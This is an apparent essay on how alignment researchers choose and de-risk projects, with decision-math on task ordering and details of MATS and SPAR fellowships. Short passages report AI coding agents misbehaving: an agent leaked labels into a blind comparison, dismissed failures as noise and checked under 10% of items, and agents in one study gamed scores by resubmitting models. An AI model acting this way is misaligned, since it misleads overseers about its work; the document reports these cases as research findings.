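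Perez acknowledges that a purely bottom-up approach works less well for junior researchers without a mentor to check their direction. It also works poorly for some topics. Before Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents" (models that behave well until a trigger appears), his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of flawed model were worth building, a question no quick experiment could have settled.

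One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, called Perez's approach a recipe for mediocre projects. The commenter argued that such projects would reliably lead to publications, but that someone else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that the two of them might disagree about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. The criticism is stronger now, because far more people can run a test that takes an afternoon with a public model.

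### Where Perez and Nanda differ

Perez and Nanda both advise working quickly and running low-effort tests first. In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda suggests asking how you could find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed, but he also warns that rushing carelessly introduces bugs that waste more time later.

Perez and Nanda differ somewhat on reading. Perez thinks papers generally teach less than running your own experiments. He makes exceptions for the start of a project, for papers very close to the current work, and for areas with a large relevant literature, such as defending models against jailbreaks. He used to read for a month before choosing a project, later read very little, and now skims a new area to see whether more reading would be worthwhile. Nanda puts more emphasis on knowing what others have found, but he also keeps early reading short, so the difference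 for a new fellow might be a few days.

The larger difference between Perez and Nanda is in what they count as progress. Perez describes success as having ideas that work, raising the target metric, and ending up with a method better than any other. Nanda also counts good evidence that a hypothesis is false. Perez does say that every experiment is a win if people learn from it, but his weights favor people whose ideas work. Nanda has moved closer to Perez since adopting proxy tasks as an objective check on his research.

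### Coding agents and shorter loops

Hughes and Perez already called AI coding tools essential in January 2025, when people used them mainly to complete or rewrite pieces of code. Researchers can now test an idea with much less work by using coding agents, which write, run and debug whole programs.

Kane, a MATS fellow, writes that he had never used a GPU, the type of chip that runs these experiments, before he started the program in January 2026. At first he ran experiments overnight, much as Perez recommends. Then he realized that 32 GPUs could do in half an hour what two did in eight hours, and that MATS was paying. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote his code, but his mentors still encouraged him to move faster.

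Kane's attention became the new limit. He could supervise agents on two serious experiments at once, but when he tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws. Some mistakes were easy to miss. When he asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, Claude would put the name of the behavior in the file name that the reviewer saw. It also dismissed failures as noise and checked fewer than 10% of the items it was supposed to. Kane was using models from early 2026 and expected his advice about them to become outdated quickly.

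Supervisors can now use agents for work they used to give to students. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Simon Willison (2026), used to explore a new idea by putting together a rough test himself or asking a student to run something short, and they went deeper if it looked promising. Now he does that first step with Claude Code and a few days of GPU time. Mentors therefore have less need for a junior collaborator whose main strength is quick first tests. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact tells participants in its research sprints to let AI write the code and to spend the time they save on more experiments and writing.

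### AI agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also let agents choose the experiments. Chen was an Anthropic fellow. The team picked ten failures, including sycophancy and deception, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduced each one in a small open model. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

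Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that left any benchmark unimproved therefore scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

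For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted each idea once and never saw a result, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. The experiment shows the value of fast feedback, not that agents have better ideas. A fellow who relied on overnight runs would need more than two full MATS programs to see 150 results.

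Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion about where to start may add little once a problem has a good set of benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as best involved cheating.

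Agents have done much worse when they had no score to improve. In a July 2026 study, summarized in MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers rated the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues blamed the agents' poor judgment of what was publishable, failure to abandon dead ends and unimaginative responses to flaws in the research design.

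*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment more directly by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Baig was also an Anthropic fellow. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident. They estimate that another researcher would choose the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most models did little better than guessing.

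With only 92 pairs, 60% is less than two standard errors above chance, and the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about what will work. Still, *TASTE* and the Kirgis study both suggest that models are worse at deciding what is worth doing than at doing it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examined more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas and found that models often chose the same topics as human researchers but rarely the specific approaches that people went on to use. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged that, compared with the human papers, the AI proposals were weakest in their chance of success.

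### Whether to keep teaching speed

Writing code quickly now matters less, but Perez's 45% covers more than coding. It includes designing the smallest experiment that would answer a question and noticing when you are stuck. These skills matter more when experiments take less time, because fellows use them more often. If an experiment takes four hours to code and one hour to plan and check, planning and checking take 20% of the fellow's time. That share rises to 67% if an agent cuts the coding to half an hour.

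Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides similar evidence from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Fellows therefore still need to learn the technical basics, to give good instructions and to catch errors like the ones Kane found.

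Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. If work is divided this way, one of the most valuable things a fellow can learn is how to turn a vague worry into a measurement that would be hard to game. Some problems are hard to measure this way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment includes important tasks that are hard to define and supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Fellows working on such problems need skepticism, which Perez's weights leave out.

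MATS already tests for some of this judgment. For summer 2026, it gave empirical-track applicants a main score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Many also took a research-taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports almost no correlation between the two scores among 393 applicants. The scores were about equally good at predicting which applicants mentors would rank for a place, though neither was very good. Because MATS had already screened applicants using the main score, that score probably looks less useful than it is. Another problem with the taste test is that 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored about as high on it, on average, as MATS's top group.

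Mentors can teach judgment with exercises that don't depend on coding speed. In *TasteVal* (2026), experts design experiments and interpret the results while the same AI agent writes everyone's code, so differences in their scores mostly reflect their decisions. A mentor could give several fellows the same problem, agent and computing budget, then compare what they chose to run. Fellows could also score proposals as Baig and colleagues did, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements. In that study, agreement between researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for the confident ratings made after it. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

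## The reasoning behind de-risking, and what a deadline does to it

Perez and Nanda both recommend Steinhardt's essay *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) for the reasoning behind their advice to test ideas quickly. Steinhardt treats a project as a game with many rounds. In each round the researcher chooses an action, spends an uncertain amount of time on it and learns something. The aim is to finish the project quickly or find out quickly that it can't work. His rule is to choose the action that reduces uncertainty fastest.

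Steinhardt made little progress for more than a year before he started working this way, and afterwards he completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes also helped, and this is only one person's record. Even his faster pace is slower than one project per 12-week program.

### Choosing what to do first

Many people begin with the easiest part of a project. When Steinhardt did this, he would often finish the easy parts, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while making sure an algorithm had the right statistical properties, then realize it was too inflexible for realistic uses.

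Starting with the hardest part is often better, but "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow to finish. A tricky calculation of a familiar kind may take days and still be almost certain to work. If the project also depends on a two-hour test of something new, the researcher should run the test first, because if it fails, the calculation is unnecessary.

The right order therefore depends on both time and risk. Suppose a fellow wants to detect sycophancy from a model's activations. Step A is to write a large set of realistic test conversations, which takes one week and has a 90% chance of success. Step B is to get a detector working on a small existing dataset, which takes three weeks and has a 40% chance. The project needs both steps, the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the other, and the fellow stops at the first failure.

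A fellow who starts with A spends a week on it and goes on to B 90% of the time, so the expected time is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 weeks. Starting with B takes 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 weeks on average. The project has a 36% chance of success either way, so starting with B is better.

In general, if a step takes time t and succeeds with probability p, A should come first when

t_A + p_A × t_B < t_B + p_B × t_A

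which rearranges to

(1 − p_A)/t_A > (1 − p_B)/t_B.

The fellow should order the steps from highest to lowest (1 − p)/t, the chance of failure per unit of time. Here that is 0.1 per week for A and 0.2 for B, so B comes first. The rule works for any number of steps. Swapping two neighboring steps doesn't change the time spent before them or the chance of getting past both, so a researcher can improve any list that is out of order by swapping misordered neighbors until it is sorted. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues point out in *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) that three people discovered this rule independently in the 1960s.

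If the steps are alternatives and one success is enough, the best order can reverse. The rule for that case is to try them in descending order of p/t (Ünlüyurt, 2025, *Sequential testing problem*). If A and B were two ways of building the same detector, starting with A would take 1.3 weeks on average and starting with B would take 3.6.

### Steinhardt's two measures

Steinhardt measures how informative a task is in two ways. The first is expected time saved, which is the chance that the task fails multiplied by the length of the work the researcher could then skip. In the sycophancy project, doing A first saves 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 weeks on average, and doing B first saves 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 weeks. The second is the task's chance of failure divided by the time it takes, or (1 − p)/t. For two tasks, both measures always give the same order. Steinhardt considers expected time saved impractical for longer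 projects because ten tasks, for example, have 3.6 million possible orders, whereas sorting by the ratio avoids searching through them.

His second measure assumes that a researcher may discover a failure at any moment during a task, not just at the end. The failure rate is then −ln(p)/t. The table compares the two assumptions for the sycophancy project and two of Steinhardt's examples.

| Tasks and chances of success | Failure appears at the end: (1 − p)/t | Failure can appear at any moment: −ln(p)/t |
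|---|---|---|
| A: 1 week, 90%. B: 3 weeks, 40% | 0.10 and 0.20 per week, so B first | 0.11 and 0.31 per week, so B first |
| Easy: 30 minutes, 90%. Hard: 4 hours, 40% | 0.20 and 0.15 per hour, so easy first | 0.21 and 0.23 per hour, so hard first |
| Long: 12 hours, 90%. Short: 2 hours, 65% | 0.01 and 0.18 per hour, so short first | 0.01 and 0.22 per hour, so short first |

The measures differ on the middle pair because a hard task that can fail at any moment takes 157 minutes on average instead of 240. Dividing the 60% chance of failure by that shorter time gives the second measure, so both follow the same rule. An overnight training run that shows nothing until morning fits the first assumption better, while a proof that could break at any line fits the second.

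Steinhardt admits he makes such numbers up. In practice he only sorts tasks into rough bands of likely success, which is often precise enough. In the sycophancy project, for example, B should come first unless its chance of success is above 70%.

### Testing a step before completing it

Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks this way makes a researcher two to three times as efficient, although in the sycophancy project it saves only 0.3 weeks. He expects a much larger gain from de-risking each step before trying to complete it.

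For example, the fellow could first spend two days (0.4 weeks) on a crude detector. Suppose this exposes two thirds of the detectors that would have failed and never rejects one that would have worked. The fellow then stops after two days 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, B's chance of success rises to 67%, and the remaining work takes about 3.67 weeks on average. The expected total falls from 3.4 weeks to 0.4 + 0.6 × 3.67 = 2.6 weeks.

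De-risking also helps when one step has to follow another. A researcher can't train a model before preparing the data, but can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before processing millions.

Another of Steinhardt's techniques is to measure a ceiling on performance by replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats. If the sycophancy detector is supposed to trigger a second model that rewrites bad replies, the fellow can replace the detector with human labels. If the rewritten replies are no better even with perfect labels, there is no reason to build the detector for this purpose. But this test would teach the fellow little if everyone already expected the rewriting to work and doubted only the detector.

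### When a failed test means little

A crude test will sometimes reject a good idea. One commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* argued that abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify, and that one failed attempt teaches researchers little they can use elsewhere. Suppose a fellow thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and that a quick implementation would work 30% of the time if the idea is right and never if it is wrong. After one failure, the idea still has a 41% chance of being right. Five failures with unrelated causes would lower that to 14%.

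Steinhardt largely agrees. He warns that someone who says an approach failed may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to implement it. He therefore asks why each attempt failed and looks for an argument that rules out the whole approach. He once spent months on several approaches before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he'd had enough data to tell after a couple of weeks. He doesn't rule out an idea just because he feels pessimistic or is losing motivation. This standard is easier to meet in mathematics, where one counterexample can end an approach, than in machine learning, where a training method might fail because of the idea, the data or the learning rate.

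A second difficulty is knowing which part of a project is riskiest. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, teaches students to find the biggest risk in a project, which he calls vectoring, and then to reduce it within a week or two, which he calls velocity. Andy Matuschak, in *Michael Bernstein*, a 2023 note on one of the lectures, doubts that people can reliably find the biggest risk. He often can't tell where the most important uncertainty lies, and suspects that charting it out is self-deception. He still likes the short cycles of asking and answering questions. Researchers can apply the ordering rule with rough estimates, but they can't rank a risk that nobody has thought of.

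Researchers can partly get around this by choosing a risk that is important and easy to test, even if it may not be the biggest. Brando Miranda (2026), who teaches vectoring, gives the example of a paper he co-authored on "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. The team suspected that the jumps came from how people measured the skills: the scoring method, test sets that were too small, or too few model sizes between the small and large ones. Building larger test sets would have meant writing and checking new questions, and training one more large model would have cost at least a million dollars. Changing the scoring method required neither, so the team tested that first.

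It was also a plausible explanation, because many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises smoothly from 50% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%, a jump that can look like a new ability. The p/t rule applied here because any one of the three explanations would have supported the team's suspicion.

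The commenter on Perez's guide preferred Bernstein's emphasis on velocity for similar reasons. If single failures are uninformative, researchers can try many approaches until one gives an insight that generalizes. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would produce at least one success 65% of the time. But attempts at the same problem are rarely independent. If half of all problems are hopeless and each attempt on the others has a 20% chance, the average attempt still has a 10% chance, but ten attempts at one problem produce a success only 45% of the time. After ten failures, the problem has a 90% chance of being hopeless, so fast attempts also help a fellow decide when to leave a problem.

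Alignment researcher Leo Gao adds that skilled people can take on bolder ideas. He thinks of each project as having a risk budget, perhaps a 10% chance of failure for incremental work and 90% for something very ambitious. In his view, as much of that risk as possible should come from the central idea, and as little as possible from things like slow or faulty code. Suppose the idea has a 40% chance of being right and the project also needs four routine pieces of engineering. A beginner who completes each piece 90% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding overall. An expert who completes each piece 99% of the time could choose an idea with only a 27% chance of being right and have the same overall odds. Coding agents may give fellows some of this advantage, as long as the fellows catch the agents' mistakes.

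### Adding a deadline

The ordering rule minimizes expected time, but a fellow with a deadline must also consider the longest a project could take. In the model that Agnetis and colleagues use, where every test takes equally long, the only reason to run tests at the same time is to meet a deadline. Two fellows working on A and B in parallel would finish within three weeks instead of four. But they would use 3.8 person-weeks on average instead of 3.4, because they would often complete A for a project that then failed at B.

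A deadline can also affect which project is worth starting. In this invented example, a safe project has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 1 unit by week 8. An ambitious project has a 30% chance of producing a result worth 5 units, but produces nothing before week 24. On average, the ambitious project is worth 1.5 units and the safe one 0.8. If only results from the first ten weeks count, the ambitious project is worth nothing, while the safe one is still worth 0.8.

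Now suppose the program continues unfinished work with probability e. The ambitious project is then worth 1.5 × e, which exceeds 0.8 when e is above about 0.53. MATS extends about three quarters of its fellows, but e is the chance for a fellow whose project has no results yet, which could be lower.

The comparison assumes that a fellow does only one project. In 24 weeks, a fellow could do three safe projects worth 2.4 units in total, and the ambitious result would have to be worth more than 8 units to beat them. The comparison therefore applies best when good safe ideas are scarce or a second and third safe project would add little. It also ignores what fellows learn, any partial results, and the difference between a result's value to the world and its value to the fellow's career. If an employer gave only twice as much credit for the ambitious result as for the safe one, the fellow would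 do better with the safe project even if an extension were guaranteed.

An early test makes a large difference. Suppose a two-week test would show for certain whether the ambitious project can succeed. In the 70% of cases where it can't, the fellow still has eight weeks for the safe project. Trying the ambitious project first is now worth 1.5 × e + 0.7 × 0.8, which exceeds 0.8 when e is above 0.16. If the test took three weeks, the fellow would no longer have time to finish the safe project by week 10. No real test is this conclusive, but the example shows why de-risking is especially useful at the start of a short program.

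*On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models a related choice, with startup founders as the main example. A founder can carry out an initial idea, which may be unworkable, or search for a better one. Searching brings progress at a known average rate, but turning that progress into a solution takes more time. Near the deadline, a new idea would come too late, so the founder returns to the first one even if it already looks doubtful. A fellow may do the same in the last weeks of a program.

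In the model, a shorter deadline also sometimes leads to earlier exploration. With plenty of time, an optimistic founder starts with the initial idea, because a quick success saves effort, and explores only if it fails. In one of Carnehl and Schneider's examples, the idea starts with a 75% chance of being workable. A founder with no deadline switches to exploring once failed attempts have reduced that chance to 67%. With a moderately tight deadline, the founder may explore from the start, while there is still time to use what they find. With a very short deadline, the founder never explores.

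Exploring first gives the founder a better chance of solving the problem in time, but takes more work. Fellows whose stipend covers a fixed term may gain little from finishing early. If so, under the model, exploring first is the better choice for them, provided the term is long enough to use the results.

### Narrow questions without a deadline

Researchers may choose cautious questions even without a program deadline. Carnehl and Schneider (2025), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, represent research questions as points on a line. The answers follow a random path, so nearby questions tend to have similar answers, and people can guess an unknown answer from the known ones around it. The variance of a guess measures its uncertainty, and people act on the guess only if the variance is below some limit, set at 1 in the numbers below.

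A discovery at distance d beyond existing knowledge is then worth d − d²/6, for distances up to 4. This value peaks at 1.5, when d = 3. Answering a question very close to existing knowledge adds little because people could already guess the answer, while answering a distant one leaves a gap between the new answer and existing knowledge, where guesses are poor.

Searching for an answer also takes resources, and it takes more as the distance d and the probability ρ of finding the answer rise. Researchers therefore maximize ρ × (d − d²/6) − k × d, where k is larger when research takes more resources or the researcher wants a higher ρ. The best distance is 3 × (1 − k/ρ), which is below 3 whenever research takes any resources. Near the peak in value, a slightly closer question is almost as valuable and takes fewer resources to answer.

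Carnehl and Schneider show that researchers who extend existing knowledge choose a distance between 2 and 3. Since a discovery at distance 2 is worth 1.33, narrowness alone reduces the immediate value by at most 11%. Researchers also fail more often than society would like, because they take into account the effort of searching, which the people who use their results don't.

The model gives a funder a reason to support what Carnehl and Schneider call moonshots, questions more distant than the one with the greatest immediate value. A discovery at distance 6 is worth only about 1.15 at first, but the next researcher can work on the middle of the gap, using known answers on both sides. The variance there is 1.5, compared with 3 for a question three units beyond the edge, so the same chance of success takes half as much effort. Filling the gap adds another 1.85, for a total of 3. This equals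 the value of two ideal steps and exceeds that of the two shorter steps researchers would take by themselves. Moonshots are worthwhile only if the funder is patient and research requires neither very little nor very much effort.

*A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) removes research costs from a two-period version of the model. Researchers and society then agree on whether to extend knowledge or fill a gap, and the best plan never includes a moonshot followed by filling in. The argument for moonshots therefore depends on research being costly for the people who do it.

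Neither paper estimates how large these effects are in alignment research. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers get nothing for a failed search or for making later work easier, and a longer fellowship wouldn't necessarily change that. A mentor might do more by making experiments easier for the fellow to run, or by assigning a distant question, as the funder does in the model.

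## What the programs require, and when

A deadline's effect on a project depends on when it falls and what the fellow must submit. MATS has changed the length of its main phase several times since 2023 but has kept two milestones, a written plan partway through and a presentation at the end.

### The length of the main phase

In summer 2023, fellows had four weeks of remote training, then eight weeks for research (MATS's *Summer 2023*). The training included a general course on alignment. About a quarter of fellows attended none of the course's discussion groups, probably because many mentors had assigned their own reading (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*).

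The following winter, MATS dropped the training phase for everyone except Nanda's fellows and lengthened the research phase to 10 weeks. It also added a weekly discussion of AI strategy during the first seven weeks, so fellows gained slightly less than two weeks for research. One fellow complained that each discussion took about half a day, including the reading, and became harder to fit in as deadlines approached.

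| Cohort | Main phase | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | July 10 to September 1 | 8 |
| Winter 2023–24 | January 8 to March 15 | 10 |
| Summer 2024 | June 17 to August 23 | 10 |
| Summer 2025 | June to August | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | June to August | 12 |
| Autumn 2026 | September 28 to December 4 | 10 |
| Winter 2027 (planned) | January 19 to April 10 | 12 |

The autumn 2026 cohort, which finished on December 4, was MATS's first in that season and part of its move to three fellowships a year. Three terms have to fit around one another and the holidays, so MATS may have returned to 10 weeks more for scheduling reasons than because of any view about how long research takes.

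The extension has grown much more than the main phase. In 2023 it ran for 15 weeks, from September 18 to January 1, so a fellow who stayed on had 23 weeks of research in total. The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months and starts about two weeks after the main program, which brings the total to between 36 and 64 weeks. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' time in the program. This is about right if three quarters of fellows stay for six months after a 12-week term. If those fellows stayed for 12 months instead, the share would be 76%.

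### The research plan and the symposium

In the 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts, every fellow had to submit a research plan halfway through the main phase. In it, the fellow described a threat model (a way AI could cause serious harm) and a theory of change (how research could reduce that risk), then set out a project that followed the SMART principles (usually specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound).

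For a project on detecting sycophancy, the threat might be that models give overseers the answers they want to hear. The theory of change might be that a company could use a detector to catch such replies. The project might be to build a detector that beats a simple baseline on 500 new conversations by week 10.

A broad question, such as what chat training changes in a model, is harder to put in this form because the fellow can't yet say what would count as an answer. The fellow could still plan the exploration, for example by promising to compare two models for three weeks and then either choose a hypothesis or change topic. But a grader has less to assess in this kind of plan than in one with a defined result.

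Rocket and colleagues say MATS required the plan to teach fellows to work backward from a goal, to help MATS decide who would get an extension, and to give fellows a head start on grant applications. Many fellows reused parts of it in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. The plan therefore had to persuade a funder as well as help the fellow, and these aims can conflict when the most honest plan is to keep exploring.

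The due date has varied. For summer 2024, MATS's *Program Overview* set it about a month into a 10-week term and asked fellows to list their deliverables. In January 2026, MATS described the milestone more loosely, telling applicants that the first assignment had previously been a project proposal or a research plan.

At the end of the main phase, fellows present their work at a symposium attended by people from the wider AI safety community. In 2023 and early 2024, each fellow gave a 10-minute talk, and in early 2024 the audience graded the talks. Summer 2025 had 98 fellows, and a 10-minute talk from each would have taken more than 16 hours in total. The symposium that summer instead had 10 spotlight talks and a poster session for all the projects, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. For summer 2026, MATS listed a poster presentation as the second milestone.

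Neither milestone requires a finished paper. A fellow with an exploratory project can present a poster that shows its most interesting observations and explains what remains unclear. Whether this is wise depends partly on how MATS uses the milestones.

### Who gets an extension

For the 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts, MATS based its extension decisions mainly on mentors' endorsements, the grades for research plans, and whether fellows had raised their own funding. It valued outside grants as an independent assessment of the research. MATS now arranges the funding itself, so fellows no longer need to convince a separate funder. In January 2026 it said that it bases extension decisions on mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones, in which fellows and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

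Blind review keeps a fellow's reputation or connections from influencing the reviewers, and it also limits them to what is in the documents. If a fellow has ruled out four explanations and is close to a fifth, the mentor knows this from weekly meetings, but a reviewer knows it only if the fellow has explained it well. The mentor's endorsement can therefore protect unfinished exploratory work, while the review favors work that is clearly written up. MATS hasn't said how much weight each gets, although its *Frequently asked questions* lists both a strong project and an endorsement as things fellows need.

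MATS reports that about 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, or more than 80% according to its winter 2027 announcement. About 75% of all fellows continue. The gap between these two rates was wider in older cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Applied | Accepted | Share of applicants | Share of all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 50 | 36, with two pending | 72% | 57% |
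| Recent cohorts | – | – | – | About 80% | About 75% |

If 80% of applicants succeed and 75% of all fellows continue, about 94% must have applied, compared with 55% in summer 2023. MATS accepts only a slightly larger share of applicants than it did then, so far more fellows continue mainly because nearly all of them now apply. They may be applying more because the extension is longer and they no longer have to find their own funding. The stipend is $7,680 a month, which comes to about $46,000 over six months, not counting housing and computing.

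These are averages, and a fellow considering an ambitious project needs to know the chance of an extension without clear results. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 20 are rejected and 30 have no clear results. If rejections are spread evenly, each applicant has an 80% chance. If all 20 rejected applicants are among the 30 without clear results, the chance for that group is only 33%. In the previous section's invented example, a fellow needed a 53% chance of an extension to prefer the ambitious project to the safe one, or 16% with an early two-week test. An 80% chance is enough in both cases, but a 33% chance is enough only with the early test.

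### How streams choose projects

MATS sets the milestones for everyone, but mentors decide how their fellows find a project. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received an assignment, and the rest were in between.

Nanda's fellows do much of their exploring before the main phase. He asks applicants to choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours and at most 20, and send him what they learned, with up to two more hours for a summary. He wants a hypothesis with evidence for and against it, so applicants go through a whole project in miniature. By comparison, the coding assessment for MATS's empirical track takes three to five hours.

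About 32 people then join the online exploration phase, which ran from February 2 to March 6 for summer 2026 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). They work part-time for the first three weeks, reading, attending talks and trying projects that last a few days. They then work full-time in pairs during a final sprint, and Nanda uses the results to choose about eight people for the research phase, which started on June 1.

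In winter 2023–24, the pairs Nanda accepted continued their sprint projects. Pairs who do this start the main phase with a question and two weeks of results, so they don't spend any of the 12 weeks choosing a topic. But they face an early deadline, and only about a quarter of participants get through, a smaller share than get the extension. Nanda makes failure less of a setback by helping some of the others. In one recent round, he helped 8 to 10 of them turn their sprints into papers, and five found other mentors at MATS.

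In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, which MATS called the "megastream" until summer 2026, fellows explore in the first week of the main phase by trying out projects mentors have pitched. For summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere were due to pitch. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. They start on their assigned projects in week 2. The person who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor and has the final say on key milestones.

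In a week, a fellow can spend a day or two on each of three projects, or get four or five overnight results. This is good practice in de-risking, but the fellow is testing other people's questions and has little time to find a new one. MATS says that fellows in this stream often receive funding and mentorship after the main phase to finish their projects, usually with a paper they lead or co-lead. So the stream's mentors don't seem to expect most papers to be complete by then.

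Theory streams give fellows longer to choose what to work on. Abram Demski's fellows in agent foundations have until about week 2. In a London stream, fellows look for ways to estimate a quantity from the structure of a problem instead of by random sampling. They work on several problems at first, and the mentor expects each fellow to be working almost entirely on one by the third week (MATS).

At the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain the behavior of neural networks mathematically, the mentor and fellow decide together what the fellow will work on, based on the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on more than one project, and they typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

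In theoretical research, most of the exploration often comes after choosing a topic. The London mentor prefers applicants who can work productively without a formal problem statement, because finding a precise statement to prove is part of the job. A theorist who drops a problem in week 5 also loses less work than an experimenter who drops one after spending a month building a dataset.

| Stream | Who proposes topics | When fellows settle on one |
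|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Fellows, with suggestions from Nanda | Often during the sprint, before the main phase |
| Anthropic | Mentors, though fellows can pitch too | After about one week |
| Demski | Mentor and fellow together | By week 2 |
| London theory stream | Mentor suggests a few problems | By about week 3 |
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and fellow together | No fixed week, and often several projects |

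Other mentors set the direction before fellows arrive but may leave the details open. The mentors of an autumn 2026 stream on scheming (AI systems hiding their aims from the people overseeing them) chose the general direction, but warned applicants that they didn't know exactly what the projects would look like by September.

### What the calendar leaves for research

The mentors' advice is hard to follow within the program's schedule. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, and Nanda wants his fellows to start writing a month before a deadline. The table shows how much time remains if a fellow spends the first week choosing a project and tries to finish a paper within the main phase.

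| | 10-week term | 12-week term |
|---|---|---|
| Time left after writing | 6 to 8 weeks | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Time left after writing and choosing a project | 5 to 7 weeks | 7 to 9 weeks |
| Research plan due, if halfway through | End of week 5 | End of week 6 |
| Time between the plan and the start of writing | 1 to 3 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |

If the fellow explores until the plan is due, commits to a hypothesis in the plan and then tests it, a 10-week term allows four weeks for exploring and one to three for testing. With five overnight runs a week, the fellow would get 5 to 15 results on the hypothesis before starting to write. In a 12-week term, the fellow would have five weeks for exploring and would get 10 to 20 results. Either term would leave little time to explore again if the hypothesis turned out to be badly posed, which Nanda expects to happen often.

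A 10-week term is 17% shorter than a 12-week term, but it leaves 22% to 29% less time for research because choosing a project and writing take just as long.

A fellow can leave more time for testing by committing to a project earlier. This may be why most teams in Kane's cohort spent, by his estimate, no more than two weeks looking at possible projects. A fellow who commits at the end of week 2 of a 12-week term has six to eight weeks for testing. This works well when a mentor has already explored the question, and less well when the fellow is the first to look at it.

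Fellows can instead leave the paper for the extension. If the poster takes a week to prepare, a 12-week term leaves 10 weeks for research after the week of choosing. A six-month extension, less four weeks for writing the paper, brings the research time to about 32 weeks. In that time, a fellow could explore for three months, test one hypothesis and still have time to replace it.

But fellows have to decide what to work toward before they know whether they will get the extension. It depends on both the plan, which they write in the middle of the term, and the poster, which they present at the end. A cautious fellow would therefore aim to have a presentable result by week 10 or 12, even if the paper can wait. For this fellow, the poster is a more important deadline than the paper, although it takes much less work. The rules don't show how far fellows actually behave this way.

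### SPAR and the lab fellowships

SPAR runs longer than a MATS term but involves much less working time. Its spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16, about 13 weeks. At 5 to 20 hours a week, a participant works for 65 to 260 hours, compared with 480 in a 12-week MATS term. Two full-time weeks of writing would take 80 hours, which is more than the entire project at the low end. At the high end, two to four such weeks would leave 100 to 180 hours for everything else.

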